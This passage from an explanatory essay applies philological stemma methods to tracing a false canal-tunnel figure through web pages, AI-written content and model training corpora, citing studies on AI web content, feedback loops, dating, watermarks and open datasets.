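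An individual claim can still be traced despite all this mixture. Bacteria can acquire single genes from unrelated species, which *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated* compares to contamination. One tree can't then describe the whole genome, but each gene still has its own line of descent. A wrong number can be traced separately in the same way, because a model that has learned both 2,194 and 2,914 normally gives one or the other, not a number in between. If only 40 documents have the false figure, a tracer can reconstruct their history, however many other texts shaped the rest of the sentence. But mixture makes it much harder to say how much each of the 40 contributed.

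### When a model's answer becomes a source

Reconstructing that history gets harder once people publish what models write. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 40 Harnby pages in 2023. In 2024 a hotel owner asks it to write a web page about local sights. The model gives the correct surname and opening year, which it learned from other sources, but repeats the false length. A crawler saves the hotel's page in 2025. In 2026 another developer trains a model on the 40 Harnby pages and the hotel's page.

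Anyone who relies on shared errors alone will misplace the hotel's page. The model's corrections removed both families' mistakes but left the false length, so the page looks the way the tracer expects the lost source to look. A tree would therefore put the newest page at the root, as the apparent ancestor of the other 40.

The hotel's page also complicates the removal test. If the tracer deletes the 40 old pages and retrains the 2026 model, the hotel's page stays in the corpus, even though it would not contain the false length without them. A complete test would also require retraining the 2023 model and having it write the hotel's page again. To represent this history, the stemma has to include the 2023 model, with the 40 pages above it and the hotel's page below.

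The copying can go in a circle. If the owner of an old page corrects the surname to match the hotel's page, the old page becomes both an ancestor and a descendant of the new one. Philologists call this circular contamination, in which an ancestor has some readings newer than its descendant's. Treating each version of the page as a separate witness removes the circle, but only if somebody saved the earlier version.

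Pages like the hotel's are now common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, correcting for errors in AI-writing detection. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It is highest, at 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and private individuals, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites. A claim about a minor canal tunnel is most likely to spread on the small sites, which makes it harder to trace.

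A page can contain AI-edited text without containing a claim that came from a model, because its owner may have used the model only to correct the grammar. Even those corrections can remove the errors that help trace where a claim was copied from.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what happens to a false claim when models' articles become material for later articles. The experiment used 12 facts and four models. In each of five rounds, two writers using the same model produced short articles from 12 items. Eight of these items came from a continuing outside supply in which false accounts outnumbered correct ones three to one. From the third round, one version of the experiment gave the writers the previous round's articles as two of their items, while the other gave them more outside material instead.

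By the last round, the complete false claim appeared 7.3 percentage points more often when the articles came back, but articles that endorsed it became 8.3 points less common. The writers more often reported the claim as somebody's account without deciding whether it was true. An article can pass on a wrong number without endorsing it, so a tracer who searches only pages that assert the claim would miss part of the route.

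Liu also replaced the false details in some returned articles with vaguer wording. For the 12 facts, later articles repeated the error about as often as before, probably because the writers were still getting it from outside. Results varied between facts and models. Nobody retrained a model during the experiment, so it is closer to chatbots that search the web than to the full Harnby loop. Still, the experiment suggests that cleaning up AI-written pages will achieve little while many older copies of an error remain.

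### What dates, errors, markers and open corpora can restore

Dated crawls restore the order of events, since a page saved in 2019 can't have copied a chatbot released in 2023. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues suggest that hardly any pages from before 2022 contain AI text, so snapshots from those years are good places to look for the human part of a claim's history. In the Harnby case, the hotel's page would be missing from those snapshots, so the tracer would know not to put it at the root.

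Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to datasets, deleting any link whose supposed source was newer than the dataset that used it. But a crawl date can be much later than the page itself, and the date printed on the page may be wrong. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, discarded 2.5% of its pages because their dates were clearly unreliable. Some pages were dated after the crawl, for example, but a plausible false date would have passed this check.

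Distinctive errors restore the evidence that two texts are related, but only if they survive rewriting. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tried to identify which generator had produced passages about financial risk. Accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. Factual errors should last longer than habits of style, unless the model corrects them, as it did for the hotel. A tracer would therefore do best with errors that a model can't easily check, such as the wrong number of shafts in an obscure tunnel.

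Planted markers can recover the origin as well as part of the route. If a canal society gave each website its own version of a harmless detail, a later copy would point to one website even if its writer had combined several sources. The detail has to be in place before the copying starts, so it can't help with a mistake from 1978. It would also be a small falsehood, and bixonimania shows how far one can spread. Developers can put a hidden signal, or watermark, into a model, but *Stemma* points out that this identifies only models marked in advance.

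Open corpora supply the missing witnesses and are the only one of these remedies that also helps establish the cause. With the training text and code, a tracer can find the 40 pages, work out their families, delete one family and retrain at least a small model. But the published corpus needs to include what the developers removed. The team behind the open model K2-V2 combined 99 Common Crawl snapshots with other sources. According to *K2-V2* (2025), deleting exact duplicates removed about 17% of the documents and left 40.2 billion, and the team then grouped the near-copies into clusters. Publishing the full clusters would give a tracer much of the material for a stemma.

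Even with all of this, the tracer could explain the false length only in models trained on that corpus. If a commercial model repeats the error, its developer would have to run the removal test.
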